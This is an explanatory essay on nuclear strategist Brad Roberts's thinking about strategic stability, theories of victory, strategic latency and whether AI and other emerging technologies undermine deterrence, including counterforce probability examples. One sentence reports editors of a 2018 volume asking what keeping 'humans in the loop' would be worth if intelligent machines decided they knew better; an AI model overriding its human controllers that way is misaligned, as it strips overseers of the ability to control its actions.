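# Brad Roberts on AI, Emerging Technology and Nuclear Strategic Stability

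## Brad Roberts's career and his idea of strategic stability

Brad Roberts is an American specialist in nuclear strategy. Since 2015 he has directed the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR), a policy institute inside Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the California laboratory that designs nuclear weapons for the US government. Before that he ran policy for the Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out the purpose of US nuclear weapons and which of them the country would keep. He has written far more about deterrence than about artificial intelligence. His views on AI carry weight because he has sat on the group that advises the head of US Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces, and because his center exists to bring weapon scientists and policymakers together.

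In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe one worry about AI and nuclear weapons, which is that large numbers of sensors, AI to process their data, and accurate conventional missiles could together expose the mobile launchers a country relies on for retaliation. How alarming that is depends on what nuclear stability requires. Roberts worked out his answer to that question in government, well before he wrote about AI.

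### From Washington to Livermore

Roberts studied international relations at Stanford, the London School of Economics and Erasmus University in Rotterdam, where he earned his doctorate. He was a research fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and edited the journal *The Washington Quarterly*. From 1995 to 2009, according to Stanford University's *Brad Roberts*, he was on the research staff of the Institute for Defense Analyses in Virginia, where he focused on weapons of mass destruction. He joined the Pentagon in April 2009 as deputy assistant secretary of defense for nuclear and missile defence policy and stayed until March 2013. While there, he also worked on NATO's review of its deterrent and on setting up regular consultations with Japan and South Korea, which helps to explain why so much of his later writing concerns allies.

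Roberts was policy director of the 2010 review, the title given in official biographies such as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Brad Roberts, Ph.D*. The author's note to his 2017 article calls him only "a leader" of the nuclear and missile defence reviews. He was not the 2010 review's sole author, and some of its decisions went to the president.

After leaving the Pentagon, he spent fifteen months at Stanford as a William Perry Fellow and wrote *The Case for U.S. Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (2015). The commission's biography dates his arrival at CGSR to September 2015. But an article Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published that summer, *Roberts takes reins of Laboratory think tank*, describes him looking back on his first three months after starting in late April, so April is the better date. The Wilson Center's biography, *Dr. Brad Roberts*, which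 includes a volume he edited in 2025, still lists him as director.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory founded CGSR in 1996 as a bridge between its scientists and the policy world, according to its recruitment notice *Center for Global Security Research Postdoctoral Researcher*. Roberts told the laboratory's reporter in 2015 that he had come to help rebuild that bridge and to start a national discussion of nuclear deterrence. He also wanted fresh thinking about new forms of strategic conflict. When he publishes under his own name, he adds that the views are his and not the laboratory's.

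### Deterrence and stability

Deterrence means preventing an action by convincing an adversary that its costs and risks would exceed its benefits. A government has a strong reason not to bomb another country's cities if it expects to lose its own in return. The threat works only if the victim could still carry it out after the attack, so strategists care about second-strike capability, which means having nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Missile submarines are the usual example, because an attacker could destroy every airfield and missile silo on land and still face the missiles at sea.

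Two countries are mutually vulnerable when both have such forces and neither can protect itself from the other's retaliation. The United States and Russia have been in this position for decades. Mutual vulnerability exists whether or not governments accept it as policy, and they do not always like to admit it. Trinkunas and Lin cite the historian Francis Gavin's observation that the United States has never truly accepted that its adversaries' weapons should deter it, and that its Cold War planners kept trying to make nuclear war winnable.

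Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have no strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for a decisive advantage in peacetime. The first of these is called crisis stability. For example, if a missile carries ten warheads and sits in a silo whose location is known, an attacker can use two warheads to destroy ten. The missile's owner knows this and so has a reason to fire before the attack arrives. If the missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two to destroy one, and both sides can wait with less risk.

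Arms race stability concerns the pressure on countries to build new forces for fear of falling behind. If one country builds enough interceptors to stop a hundred missiles, its rival has a reason to build a hundred more, even if neither intends to attack.

### What the 2010 review did with the idea

Roberts (2017), in *Strategic Stability Under Obama and Trump*, gives an insider's account of how these ideas shaped policy. Officials in the Obama administration considered alternatives to strategic stability, including "mutual assured security" and "mutual assured stability", and disagreed about how to reconcile any of these ideas with the president's 2009 promise to work towards abolishing nuclear weapons. Obama settled on strategic stability.

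Many of the resulting decisions were traditional. The administration kept bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, and it cut each land-based missile to a single warhead for the reason given in the silo example. It sought overall equivalence with Russia without insisting on exactly equal numbers. It refused to take more weapons off alert because it believed that doing so could reduce crisis stability. The standard argument is that two countries with missiles off alert might race to ready them in a crisis, and the first to finish would briefly hold a dangerous advantage. The administration did invest in nuclear command and control to give the president more time to decide. It also renounced nuclear tests and new military capabilities for its warheads, hoping to avoid starting new competitions.

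With Russia, the main instrument was New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces, which Washington valued for making each side's arsenal visible and predictable to the other. The review also made strategic stability an explicit aim of the relationship with China, which no earlier administration had done. A Council on Foreign Relations task force had asked in 2009 whether China was a "small Russia" to deter or a "large North Korea" to defend against. The Jamestown Foundation's *The U.S.-China Strategic Security Relationship and the Nuclear Posture Review Report* treats the review as having settled that question by putting China in Russia's category. But Roberts writes that the administration said little about China's main question, whether the United States accepted mutual vulnerability with it. The administration assured Beijing only that American missile defences were not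 meant to cancel out China's deterrent.

Missile defence was the hard case. The administration told Moscow and Beijing that the system protecting the American homeland could not cope with a large Russian or Chinese attack, but it also promised that North Korea, or any similar state, would never be able to hold American cities at risk. The interceptors meant for states like North Korea make Russian and Chinese planners doubt what they were told.

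Non-nuclear strike weapons raised the same problem. The administration declined to replace nuclear missiles with conventional ones on a large scale. It said it wanted only a "niche capability" for fast, long-range conventional attack, which would count under New START. Meanwhile, it kept researching a gliding weapon that would have fallen outside the treaty's counting rules.

The review also prepared for "technical or geopolitical surprise." The United States would keep the ability to put extra warheads back on its missiles and to produce more forces later if needed. A technical surprise meant a problem in the American arsenal, such as a defect that takes a whole type of warhead or missile out of service, and a geopolitical surprise meant a sharp decline in relations with another power. Neither term referred to a rival's scientific breakthrough, as readers familiar with the AI debate might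 assume. Roberts names cyberspace and outer space, but not AI, as the newer fields that concerned policymakers in those years. The administration feared new kinds of crisis and arms-race instability in both.

Despite all this activity, the administration never published a clear definition of strategic stability. Roberts concedes this and says the priority was to find common ground with Russia and China in private.

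### The account in the 2015 book

Roberts wrote his book after Russia had annexed Crimea, and he called 2014 a turning point. He still defended the 2010 framework but changed its emphasis. Lutsch (2018), in the German review *Brad Roberts*, describes a shift in the chief problem for American deterrence, from an all-out attack on the United States to a limited war against its allies, which could split the alliances. Roberts writes in the book that "limited nuclear war without the prospect of major global nuclear war is plausible". The book's best-known idea, that Russia, China and North Korea each have a "theory of victory" for such a war, is part of this shift.

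Stability with Russia therefore requires more than a rough balance of long-range weapons. Roberts regards Russia's advantage in shorter-range nuclear weapons as an urgent problem for NATO, though he does not want the alliance to match it weapon for weapon. He also believes that Russian leaders feel genuinely threatened by NATO's expansion and by American missile defences.

Part of Roberts's concern about China is that if the United States cut its forces to near China's level, Beijing might decide to build up to parity. In a May 2018 Mitchell Institute talk, *Proliferation, Deterrence and Strategic Decisions*, he said that Washington had never formally accepted mutual vulnerability with China, though it might have done so in practice.

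He wants the United States to escape mutual vulnerability with North Korea and other regional challengers through missile defence, conventional forces and nuclear weapons suited to the region. This policy predates the Obama administration. Roberts (2020) recounts that Congress passed a law in 1999 committing the country to defend its territory against limited missile attack.

These three aims are compatible only within limits. In the 2018 talk Roberts, who had helped to design the policy, described the "sweet spot" that planners had once hoped for, with defences and strike forces large enough to negate a small state's arsenal but small enough not to unsettle Russia or China. He said that if North Korea went from 20 long-range nuclear missiles to 50 or 100, nobody could imagine an American posture that would handle them without troubling China.

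The same view of the world led Roberts to think that conditions for further American reductions were absent. His central conclusions were that the other nuclear-armed states were not prepared to join in, and that cutting alone would harm the United States and its allies. Disarmament would need, among other things, an international consensus against nuclear weapons. Lutsch summarises the obstacles as the attitudes of Russia, China, North Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan, and of American allies who felt more threatened than in the early 1990s and wanted firmer nuclear guarantees. Some people in allied countries had begun to discuss getting their own nuclear weapons. Roberts kept abolition as a distant goal. Defense Daily's *Nuclear Posture Review Architect* reports that he repeated his judgement on reductions at the Carnegie Endowment after he had moved to Livermore.

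### The case for a smaller arsenal

Jan Lodal, a former Pentagon and White House official, wrote the most probing reply from the disarmament side. His review, *The Future of Nuclear Weapons* (Lodal, 2016), discussed the book alongside a memoir by William Perry, a former defense secretary who had called for eliminating nuclear weapons. Roberts's Stanford fellowship was named after Perry.

Lodal notes that NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons first because Soviet tank armies outmatched its conventional forces. Those armies are gone, and he believes that American and European forces could defeat any Russian invasion without nuclear weapons. In his view, the weapons' only remaining purpose is to stop others from using theirs.

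Lodal then disputes the idea that each regional adversary adds to the forces the United States needs. Government analysts had long treated the other threats as a "lesser included case", meaning that a force large enough for Russia is large enough for the rest. By Lodal's figures, 400 detonations would destroy Russia's military and economy, and about 1,000 weapons would guarantee that many, even allowing for those that are off alert or fail. The United States had more than twice that number deployed, so he would shrink the arsenal through agreements with Moscow, not modernise it as Roberts proposed.

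Roberts tells people who want to abolish nuclear weapons that he shares their aim but that, for now, "we must cope with the reality we face". Todd Moenster, an Air Force officer, quotes the line in his review of the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. Roberts's reply does not quite answer Lodal, who was not asking for abolition.

Roberts gave a better answer in his 2018 talk. He recalled that Pentagon officials in the 1990s said that if a regional enemy used such weapons, they would turn the country into "a glass parking lot". By the end of the decade they had realized that this threat didn't help, because the military's job is to win a war in a way that secures the peace afterwards. An enemy can see this too, and may doubt that the United States would use a force built for all-out war with Russia to answer one small nuclear strike in a regional conflict. If so, the lesser included case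 is wrong about which weapons deter, even if it is right about how many are needed.

Lodal's objection still largely holds on the number of weapons. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, admired the book but noticed the same gap. He wrote in *Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that Roberts offers no military argument for a large arsenal. The case rests on what Putin, Beijing and the allies would conclude from a smaller one. Krepon also asked how the United States would "win" a limited nuclear war except by raising the stakes, and what would happen after that. Roberts does not claim to have solved this. He writes near the end of the book that the allies will "remain uncomfortably reliant on U.S. nuclear threats" that may not be fully reliable for the job.

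Lodal's arithmetic counts only Russian targets, and China's build-up has made that harder to defend. In *US Should Consider Expanding Nuclear Arsenal to Cope with China and Russia*, Gordon (2023) reported that a study group organised by the Livermore laboratory had reached the conclusion in the title. The group's finding does not establish Roberts's own position.

### A "wider angle"

By 2017 Roberts had concluded that the attempt to build stability through dialogue had largely failed. Talks with Russia had stalled over missile defence and conventional strike. China had refused an official dialogue on strategic stability, largely because it feared that openness would make the Americans more confident that they could hit Chinese forces. In June 2016 presidents Xi and Putin jointly declared that the purely nuclear idea of strategic stability was outdated and called for a "wider angle".

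Roberts wrote that American experts tend to equate stability with the nuclear balance, including the defences that affect it, while their Russian and Chinese counterparts also ask how power is distributed in the world and whether the United States will use its power to overthrow governments. He thought they were "on to something", though he did not accept their charge that America was the source of the trouble. He thought American officials responded to that charge more with instinct than with argument, and needed a better account of how their country's power affects the chances of war.

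Roberts had a second reason for finding the Cold War idea too narrow. When there are several nuclear powers, a step taken against one unsettles the others. Competition in cyberspace and outer space also adds ways for a war to start or spread, although Roberts noted a growing hope that shared vulnerability there might make governments more careful. He wrote that war has always had many dimensions, so new arenas need not change anything fundamental, but these two are unusually secretive. Governments can count missiles and submarines, but they have no practical way to measure the balance in cyberspace or in orbit, and they might not know that an attack had begun.

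## Theories of victory and strategic latency: how a rival could gain an advantage

Roberts worries more about ideas than about the secrecy of these new arenas. He believes Russia and China have thought harder about how to win a war against the United States than it has about how to win one against them. Some of his colleagues at Livermore instead see the danger in technology whose military potential nobody has yet used or, in some cases, noticed. They call this potential strategic latency.

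### What a theory of victory is

A theory of victory is a set of propositions about how one side's actions will lead the other to stop fighting on acceptable terms. Roberts used the term in his 2015 book and developed it at length in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (2020). He borrows the idea of a "culminating point" from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. A theory of victory explains how to bring the enemy's leader to this point, where he decides that fighting on would be more harmful or risky than accepting the other side's terms.

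A theory of victory is narrower than a strategy. American war colleges teach strategy as the matching of ends, ways and means. Suppose NATO wants to expel an invading army (the end) by counter-attacking (the way) with reinforcements from America (the means). Even if these fit together perfectly, the plan may fail because it doesn't explain why the invader's government would accept defeat instead of firing a nuclear weapon. That explanation is the theory of victory. Roberts wants planners to state it openly, since nobody can test an unstated assumption in a wargame.

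Roberts wrote the monograph partly in response to the National Defense Strategy Commission, a bipartisan panel chartered by Congress, which warned in 2018 that the US military could lose a war against Russia or China. The commission gave several reasons, including a long budget crisis and the demands of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. He focuses on its complaint that defence officials could not explain how they would deter or defeat a major power, and he concludes that the United States lacks concepts more than it lacks weapons.

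### The Red theory

Roberts uses the wargaming labels Red for Russia, China and North Korea, and Blue for the United States and its allies. By his account, the speed of the American victory over Iraq in 1991 and NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 alarmed Moscow and Beijing. Neither could afford to match American forces in the 1990s, so they assigned people to study the problem instead. They saw that the United States needs time to bring its forces across an ocean, and that it depends on allies and on ports and airfields that an enemy can attack.

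Roberts knows of no official Russian or Chinese document that sets out the resulting theory in one place. He pieced it together from military journals, Chinese teaching materials and years of unofficial talks with experts from both countries.

A hypothetical Russian seizure of territory from a NATO member on the alliance's northern flank shows how a rival could gain an advantage. (Russian military writers usually describe a war with NATO as a response to Western aggression.) Russia moves before American forces can arrive in strength. Once it holds the land, NATO must decide whether to accept the losses involved in taking it back. If NATO does nothing, Russia gains much more than the territory, because it has shown that the alliance no longer treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

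If NATO prepares a counter-attack, Russia tries to separate the allies from one another and from the United States. It can threaten some governments, frighten their publics, and use cyberattacks or a few conventional missiles to show how the war might harm them. The United States may then have to fight alone or stay out. If it intervenes anyway, Russia attacks American forces in the region and on their way there, and in extreme circumstances it might use a short-range nuclear weapon. If Russia still faces the loss of its army or its regime, it could make a limited strike on the American homeland.

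Russian experts write about a "prescribed dosage" of damage, large enough to sober the enemy but too small to enrage it. One of them, Sergey Brezkun, argued in 2015 for a demonstrative nuclear strike early in a war that was going badly. Roberts finds strong evidence that Russian leaders give nuclear weapons a central role in regional war, but he does not think anyone can predict from it whether or how soon they would use them.

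Red's confidence rests on three supposed advantages. First, the war would take place on Russia's or China's border and could threaten the survival of the state, while America would mainly have its reputation at stake. Second, Russia and China can strike the region from their own soil, and any American retaliation there would look like escalation. Third, their experts tend to believe that authoritarian governments decide quickly and can ignore public opposition, while democracies are easily paralysed. If these beliefs are right, Red can win without defeating the American military, simply by persuading Washington that the disputed interest is not worth further risk.

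China reasons similarly about Taiwan but gives nuclear weapons a smaller role. It has put more effort into conventionally armed missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyber operations, which it considers more usable. Chinese texts also recommend compromise in some crises, a theme Roberts finds "alarmingly difficult" to locate in Russian writing.

Russia and China's wartime plans would confront Washington with hard choices, but in peacetime they try to change the regional order in steps too small to force an American decision, for example by building bases on unoccupied reefs.

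Roberts thinks the Red theory contains a good deal of wishful thinking. It assumes that Western publics will not make sacrifices and that a limited nuclear attack would make them back down. He compares this to the miscalculations of Japan before Pearl Harbor and of Saddam Hussein before he annexed Kuwait. Leaders who are confident enough in a mistaken theory can still start a war based on it.

### The Blue answer

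Roberts therefore wants Blue, the United States and its allies, to weaken that confidence by making escalation look worse to Red's leaders at every stage. At each decision point, those leaders compare the benefits, costs and risks of escalating with those of their other options, a comparison Roberts calls their "escalation calculus."

In the NATO case, this begins before the invasion. Troops from many allied countries already serve on the northern flank, so Russia would have to kill soldiers from all of them, including the alliance's three nuclear powers. Missile defences reduce what Russia can expect to gain from a small salvo, and resilient satellites and computer networks reduce what it can expect to gain from strikes in space and cyberspace. If Russia used a nuclear weapon, NATO would respond in proportion and prepare further forces, to show Moscow that it had misjudged the alliance's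 resolve.

Roberts calls this "counter-escalation" to distinguish it from escalation dominance, which usually means the ability to outmatch an opponent at every level of violence, so that the opponent never gains by escalating. He thinks the United States cannot achieve such dominance because Russia and China have the will and the weapons to prevent it. Washington can influence what a nuclear-armed rival does next but cannot control it. This position is consistent with his earlier view of stability, since dominance over Russia would require escaping mutual vulnerability.

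Roberts also lists many weaknesses in the Blue theory. Strong forces near the front may make an attractive target, as the American fleet did at Pearl Harbor. Allies might drop out as the war widened. Washington might decide that its stake really was smaller than its enemy's.

The most serious difficulty is that the proportionate nuclear reply is supposed to sober Russian leaders without enraging them, yet Roberts doubts that Russia could do the same to the West. He writes that such finely measured punishment looks "especially unpromising" when both sides have roughly equal stakes, as they do in the Blue theory. He acknowledges that American action might enrage the enemy, but he does not explain why Blue's measured blow should work better than Red's, so Krepon's question about limited nuclear war is not fully answered.

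### The sceptics

In *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory*, a War on the Rocks essay condensed from the monograph, Roberts says that many Americans remain unpersuaded after years of his "proselytizing", though few allies do. Some of these Americans dislike the word "victory", especially in connection with nuclear weapons. This unease goes back to around 1980, when the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued that the United States needed a theory of victory for strategic nuclear war. Roberts agrees that nobody can win an all-out nuclear war. He is concerned with an enemy that uses nuclear threats, or a few nuclear weapons, to get its way in a regional conflict, and he thinks that refusing to plan for this makes it more likely.

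Other sceptics trust in American military superiority and believe that no enemy would dare to cross a major red line. Others expect Americans to out-think and out-innovate their rivals once the Americans turn to the problem. Roberts answers both groups with the commission's findings that American superiority is declining and that the rivals are already ahead in their thinking. He adds in the monograph that the Pentagon promised to out-think its adversaries but then decided in 2020 to cancel the Minerva Research Initiative, an inexpensive social science programme.

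These replies are a good argument against complacency, but they rely heavily on one panel's judgement. Evidence that the United States might lose also doesn't show that Russia or China expects to win. Roberts calls it an "unanswerable question" whether their new confidence would lead them to risk a direct war.

Roberts quotes *Victory*, a 2020 book by the just war scholar Cian O'Driscoll. Writing about war in general, O'Driscoll sets out the argument that talk of victory encourages escalation, because people who are trying to win fight harder. Roberts replies that a sound theory of victory must include the peace that follows, so a side that fights too hard has failed by its own standard.

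That answer is reasonable in theory, but it would be difficult to follow in a war. Roberts leaves open whether victory would require punishing an enemy that had used a nuclear weapon. A president who had promised victory would find it hard to settle for the old border. Roberts also values the word "victory" because it can justify sacrifice to the people asked to make it, but it could also make compromise harder to defend.

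### Where technology comes in

Cyber and space weapons appear throughout the monograph because they give both sides ways to hurt each other without using nuclear weapons. Roberts points out that, unusually, such an attack may be visible to a country's leaders but not to its public, so the leaders could give way without the political damage of being seen to do so.

The new arenas also make escalation harder to predict, though perhaps less than people think. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn described a ladder of nuclear escalation with 44 rungs, but he grouped them around a few major thresholds, such as the start of a regional war or an attack on a homeland. Roberts thinks these thresholds still matter most.

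AI is marginal to the argument, and Roberts mentions it only twice in nearly a hundred pages. He first lists it beside hypersonic missiles as a technology the United States hopes to exploit. Later he suggests, without explaining how, that applying AI to cyber and space operations would make competition there look more rewarding and disrupt existing ideas about strategic stability. He is wary of technical cures for instability in general, and names missile defence and hypersonic missiles among the weapons people have promoted as the solution.

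### Strategic latency

The Strategic Latency Project at CGSR began with technology. Its first volume, which Zachary Davis, Ronald Lehman and Michael Nacht edited in 2014, defined strategic latency as the inherent potential of technologies to bring about significant shifts in the military or economic balance of power. A chapter in *Strategic Latency* (Davis and Nacht, 2018) repeats this definition.

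Other definitions of strategic latency differ. Diplomatic Courier's *Emerging Technologies, Strategic Latency, and China's Rapid Rush Towards Innovation* quotes the 2014 book on "game-changing threats to our national security", a phrase that leaves out the benefits. Blanken and Davis, in *Technology Innovation Is Great, But Strategy Is Better*, limit the term to emerging commercial technologies. But according to NSI (2019), Davis told a panel that the technology could be "new or old", a definition that seems to cover almost any technology.

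The concept of strategic latency belongs to Roberts's center and his colleagues rather than to him, and he had a supporting role in this work. The first volume appeared before he came to Livermore, and Davis and Nacht call Lehman, his predecessor as director, the idea's "intellectual godfather". They thank Roberts, among several others, for support and guidance, but he neither edited the 2018 book nor wrote a chapter in it. He also did not edit the third volume, *Strategic Latency Unleashed* (Davis, Gac and colleagues, 2021), which considers what technological change means for special operations forces.

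### How potential becomes a weapon

*Strategic Latency and World Order* (Davis 2011) gives the fullest explanation. Davis was puzzled that governments leave so much military potential unused. Scores of countries run nuclear power reactors, which would make it easier to build a bomb, yet only nine had built an arsenal. Sweden, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil came close but stopped. Chemical and biological weapons have also spread less than would be expected from how easy they are to make.

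Davis concludes that access to technology is rarely the main obstacle to building a weapon. A government turns latent potential into a weapon when political pressures give it the intention to do so, and he considers insecurity the strongest of these pressures. Some governments may deliberately stop just short of building one. He gives the example of Japan, whose civilian nuclear and missile programmes leave it close to a bomb that it has chosen not to build. That choice may depend on whether Japan continues to trust American protection.

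He also saw the old restraints weakening. Governments once developed many critical technologies in secret, but private companies now produce most of the new ones. Small-scale manufacturing could also put dangerous materials within reach of small groups. He recommended restraint, openness about research and international norms, but doubted that any of these would stop a determined state.

A chapter by Celeste Chen, Jacob Andriola and James Giordano in the 2018 volume traces this process in Chinese neuroscience. China attracts foreign researchers to state institutions and funds civilian brain research. Its patent rules are loose enough for the government to take over the results, which the military could then use. Each step resembles ordinary science policy, so an intelligence agency would struggle to tell when a threat had begun. Chen, Andriola and Giordano describe what China could do with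 this research and do not claim that it has built a weapon.

### AI, and the problem of prediction

AI features more in the 2018 volume than in Roberts's monograph, but the contributors disagree about its importance. The futurist James Canton suggests that it could revolutionise intelligence work and attack warning. Joseph Pilat uses nuclear weapons as the standard and argues that few if any current technologies match them. Davis and Nacht note that AI and cyberattacks would not count as true strategic weapons by that standard. The editors also raise the fear that people could lose control of intelligent machines, and ask what a military promise to keep "humans in the loop" would be worth if the machines decided that they knew better.

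The project's record shows how hard forecasting is. In 2011 Davis listed cyber, space, lasers and geo-engineering (deliberate large-scale changes to the environment) as the technologies that had already "crossed the tipping point", but did not include AI. He warned in the same article that nobody could predict which discoveries would change world history. Seven years later Davis and Nacht remained sceptical of predictive models and described their book as a "heuristic device" for organising research.

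One contributor, Daniel Tapia-Jimenez, proposed a test that counts a technology as strategically important if it meets at least two of several criteria, such as changing technical capabilities or belief systems. He tried it on submarine-launched missiles, whose importance was already known, and then applied it to 3D printing. The criteria still require much judgement to apply, and they do not predict when a government will act.

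Latency is of little use for forecasting, because a technology's potential can be called latent whether or not a country later turns it into a weapon. Davis's claim that insecurity drives governments to use what they have is more useful, because historians could check it against cases. Analysts can also use the concept of latency to decide where to look, though this leads to false alarms. Wes Spain's chapter in the 2018 volume describes how intelligence agencies have incentives to exaggerate some dangers, such as biological threats and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles.

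Even a correct forecast of a technology would leave its effect on stability uncertain. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2021) argues that the effect depends on who holds the technology. He thinks new weapons in American and allied hands would probably reinforce the existing order, whereas China and Russia want to disrupt it. Moscow and Beijing are unlikely to be reassured by this argument, and Davis warned that pressing a technological advantage can drive an adversary to rash action.

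Lehman argues that the United States did well after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 because it could respond effectively. He concludes that this ability matters more than reacting to every advance that might become a threat. Davis and Nacht also warn that an enemy can defeat even the most advanced weapons if the strategy behind them ignores the enemy's aims and culture. The latency project's position here is close to that of Roberts, who concluded in 2021 that new technology favours the side that has best prepared to use it.

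## Does new technology undermine nuclear deterrence? Roberts's 2021 assessment

Roberts's conclusion about preparation comes from a literature review he completed in February 2021, his fullest discussion of AI. In *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability*, Roberts (2021) assessed what researchers at universities and think tanks had written about newer military technologies. He calls these "emerging and disruptive technologies" (EDTs), a label common in that literature, and names cyber, space and AI as the chief ones. He expects them to make crises less stable, but thinks they will probably have only a marginal effect on the nuclear threshold, the point at which a government would decide to use nuclear weapons.

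### How Roberts sorted the research

Roberts wrote the review for a joint project with the European Leadership Network, a think tank. Andrew Futter of the University of Leicester had already catalogued nearly 300 publications on the subject. A CGSR team led by Jacek Durkalec chose about 75 items for an annotated bibliography, all in English and available by the end of 2020. Introducing the bibliography in *Multi-Domain Complexity and Strategic Stability in Peacetime, Crisis, and War*, Roberts (2021) explains that the team preferred studies of how several technologies interact, because policymakers have to deal with them all at once. He calls this "multi-domain complexity". The team thought one or two examples of each argument were enough, so the bibliography shows the range of arguments but not which side most experts took.

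Roberts then listed fourteen things that the new technologies might affect.

| Phase | Possible impacts |
|---|---|
| War (six) | The start of a war; the value of striking first; control of the fighting; incentives to use nuclear weapons; the restoration of deterrence; de-escalation and the end of the war |
| Crisis (four) | Judging what the adversary will do; consulting and deliberating; signalling to adversaries and allies; combining operations for strategic effect |
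| Peacetime (four) | Gaining new advantages; willingness to accept mutual restraint; verifying treaties; alliances |

Researchers had written most about war and least about peacetime. When the team found no published analysis of a question, Roberts sometimes used summaries of his center's workshops. One participant had suggested that an attack on a country's leadership could leave nobody to negotiate an end to the war.

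### Claims and counter-claims

Under most of these headings, Roberts presents opposing propositions and illustrates them with quotations from other writers, whose views he does not necessarily share.

One dispute is over whether a country can still count on being able to retaliate. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons are eroding the foundation of nuclear deterrence. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson reply that AI may bring modest improvements but "cannot fundamentally alter the calculus that underpins deterrence by punishment".

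Roberts also considers how wars start. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin fear that new weapons will leave American leaders too little time to detect an attack and order a response. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, expects AI to have a fairly modest effect on war between states unless it reaches "truly science fiction levels", because governments go to war for political reasons. But Roberts quotes Horowitz's warning that a country fighting at machine speed could lose faster as well as win faster, which might put pressure on it to strike first.

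In a 2019 paper, Zachary Davis of the latency project offers arguments for both sides of the debate about reading an adversary's intentions. He writes that combinations of new technologies could produce surprises and add to the fog of war. He also expects machine learning to help intelligence analysts combine many sources, which would benefit stability if it led to better decisions.

Horowitz and several colleagues suggest that AI could help with verification by automatically testing software for known weaknesses. Forrest Morgan of RAND reports that some governments worry AI systems are so opaque that nobody could tell whether the signatories of a ban were obeying it.

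Some of these propositions are compatible. For example, AI could help an analyst on an ordinary day but mislead the same analyst in a crisis, when the enemy is working hard to deceive. Pairing the propositions does not show when each would apply. Roberts recommends testing them against each other in debates and wargames.

Roberts complains that many researchers assume, rather than demonstrate, that a technology is "disruptive" and therefore dangerous. He points out that all new technologies disrupt something, often for the better, and that a skilled competitor may benefit. Researchers also call technologies destabilising without saying what stability requires, as if everyone agreed on that. He adds that nearly every hypothesis has produced a counter-hypothesis, and that researchers may struggle to settle the arguments because there is so little real data.

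Roberts also criticises researchers for seldom saying how long a technology will take to mature. When they conflate the different timelines, they give a misleading picture of nearly unmanageable complexity. Most of these researchers work outside government and lack the perspective of an official who has to make decisions in a crisis.

### Roberts's own argument

Roberts says a reader could draw two very different stories from this material. In the first, all the worst predictions come true and the complexity overwhelms governments, ending in catastrophe. He rejects it because it requires many problems to arrive at nearly the same time, and they are developing at different rates. In the second, governments see the risks and choose caution over competition. He rejects this too, because no major power can risk standing aside if that would leave it badly exposed.

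Roberts himself sees "nothing in the technology portfolio that promises complete success" in removing an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons or to harm the attacker's vital interests in other ways. Because an attacker would still face unacceptable punishment, he infers that new technology will probably have a marginal effect on the nuclear threshold. He grants that the caution nuclear weapons have imposed on major powers may be eroding, but he thinks even the most capable country could not undo that caution.

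Roberts is therefore hopeful about peacetime. New technology encourages governments to seek an advantage by moving first, but he expects them to remain vulnerable to each other however long they compete. Once they lose hope of a lasting advantage, they may be willing to accept restraint. For crises, he suggests informal "rules of the road" and perhaps formal agreements, but he expects governments to adopt them only after a near miss, and only if diplomats champion them.

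Roberts calls these conclusions preliminary. They take up little more than a page, and he does not say which of the studies persuaded him, so readers have to judge the argument by its premises.

### The odds of destroying every weapon

A hypothetical example shows why the first premise is plausible. Suppose a country keeps 200 nuclear warheads in separate places, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent, so there is about an 87 percent chance that at least one survives. To cut the chance of any surviving to 1 percent, the attacker's failure rate would have to fall from one warhead in 100 to about one in 20,000.

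Now suppose that the attacker relies on a single AI system that combines data from satellites, drones and undersea sensors. The system has a 99 percent chance of finding every warhead and a 1 percent chance of finding none, and the attacker destroys every warhead the system finds. Each warhead is as likely to survive as before, and on average two still survive. But the outcomes are no longer independent. Either all 200 warheads survive or none do, so the chance that at least one survives falls from 87 percent to 1 percent.

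Real arsenals lie somewhere between these cases, because warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together. If ten submarines carried the 200 warheads and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of sinking each one, the chance that at least one submarine would survive would be about 10 percent.

Press's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, written for a Tokyo symposium in December 2023, centres on the possibility that many weapons could fail together. He complains that sceptics examine each new sensor alone, when a military would use it as part of a hunting system after years of watching the enemy's habits and practising the search. He says a few breakthroughs could turn submarines from a country's safest weapons into its most vulnerable ones, with no sign that this had happened. He notes that during parts of the Cold War the United States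 was trailing all the Soviet submarines, and Moscow often did not know which side had the advantage.

Press proposes a mixture of forces, so that an attacker has to solve several different problems. In the invented example, suppose the AI system can find only the 100 warheads on submarines, and the attacker must hit the other 100 separately in their silos. The chance that at least one warhead survives rises from 1 percent to about 64 percent.

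### The counterforce debate

Lieber and Press are the best-known critics of the belief that retaliation is secure. They study "counterforce", meaning attacks on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 International Security policy brief, they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. If misses are independent, two such warheads would have a 99 percent chance of destroying each silo, as in the invented example. A third would raise that to 99.9 percent and reduce the chance that at least one of 200 silos would survive to about 18 percent.

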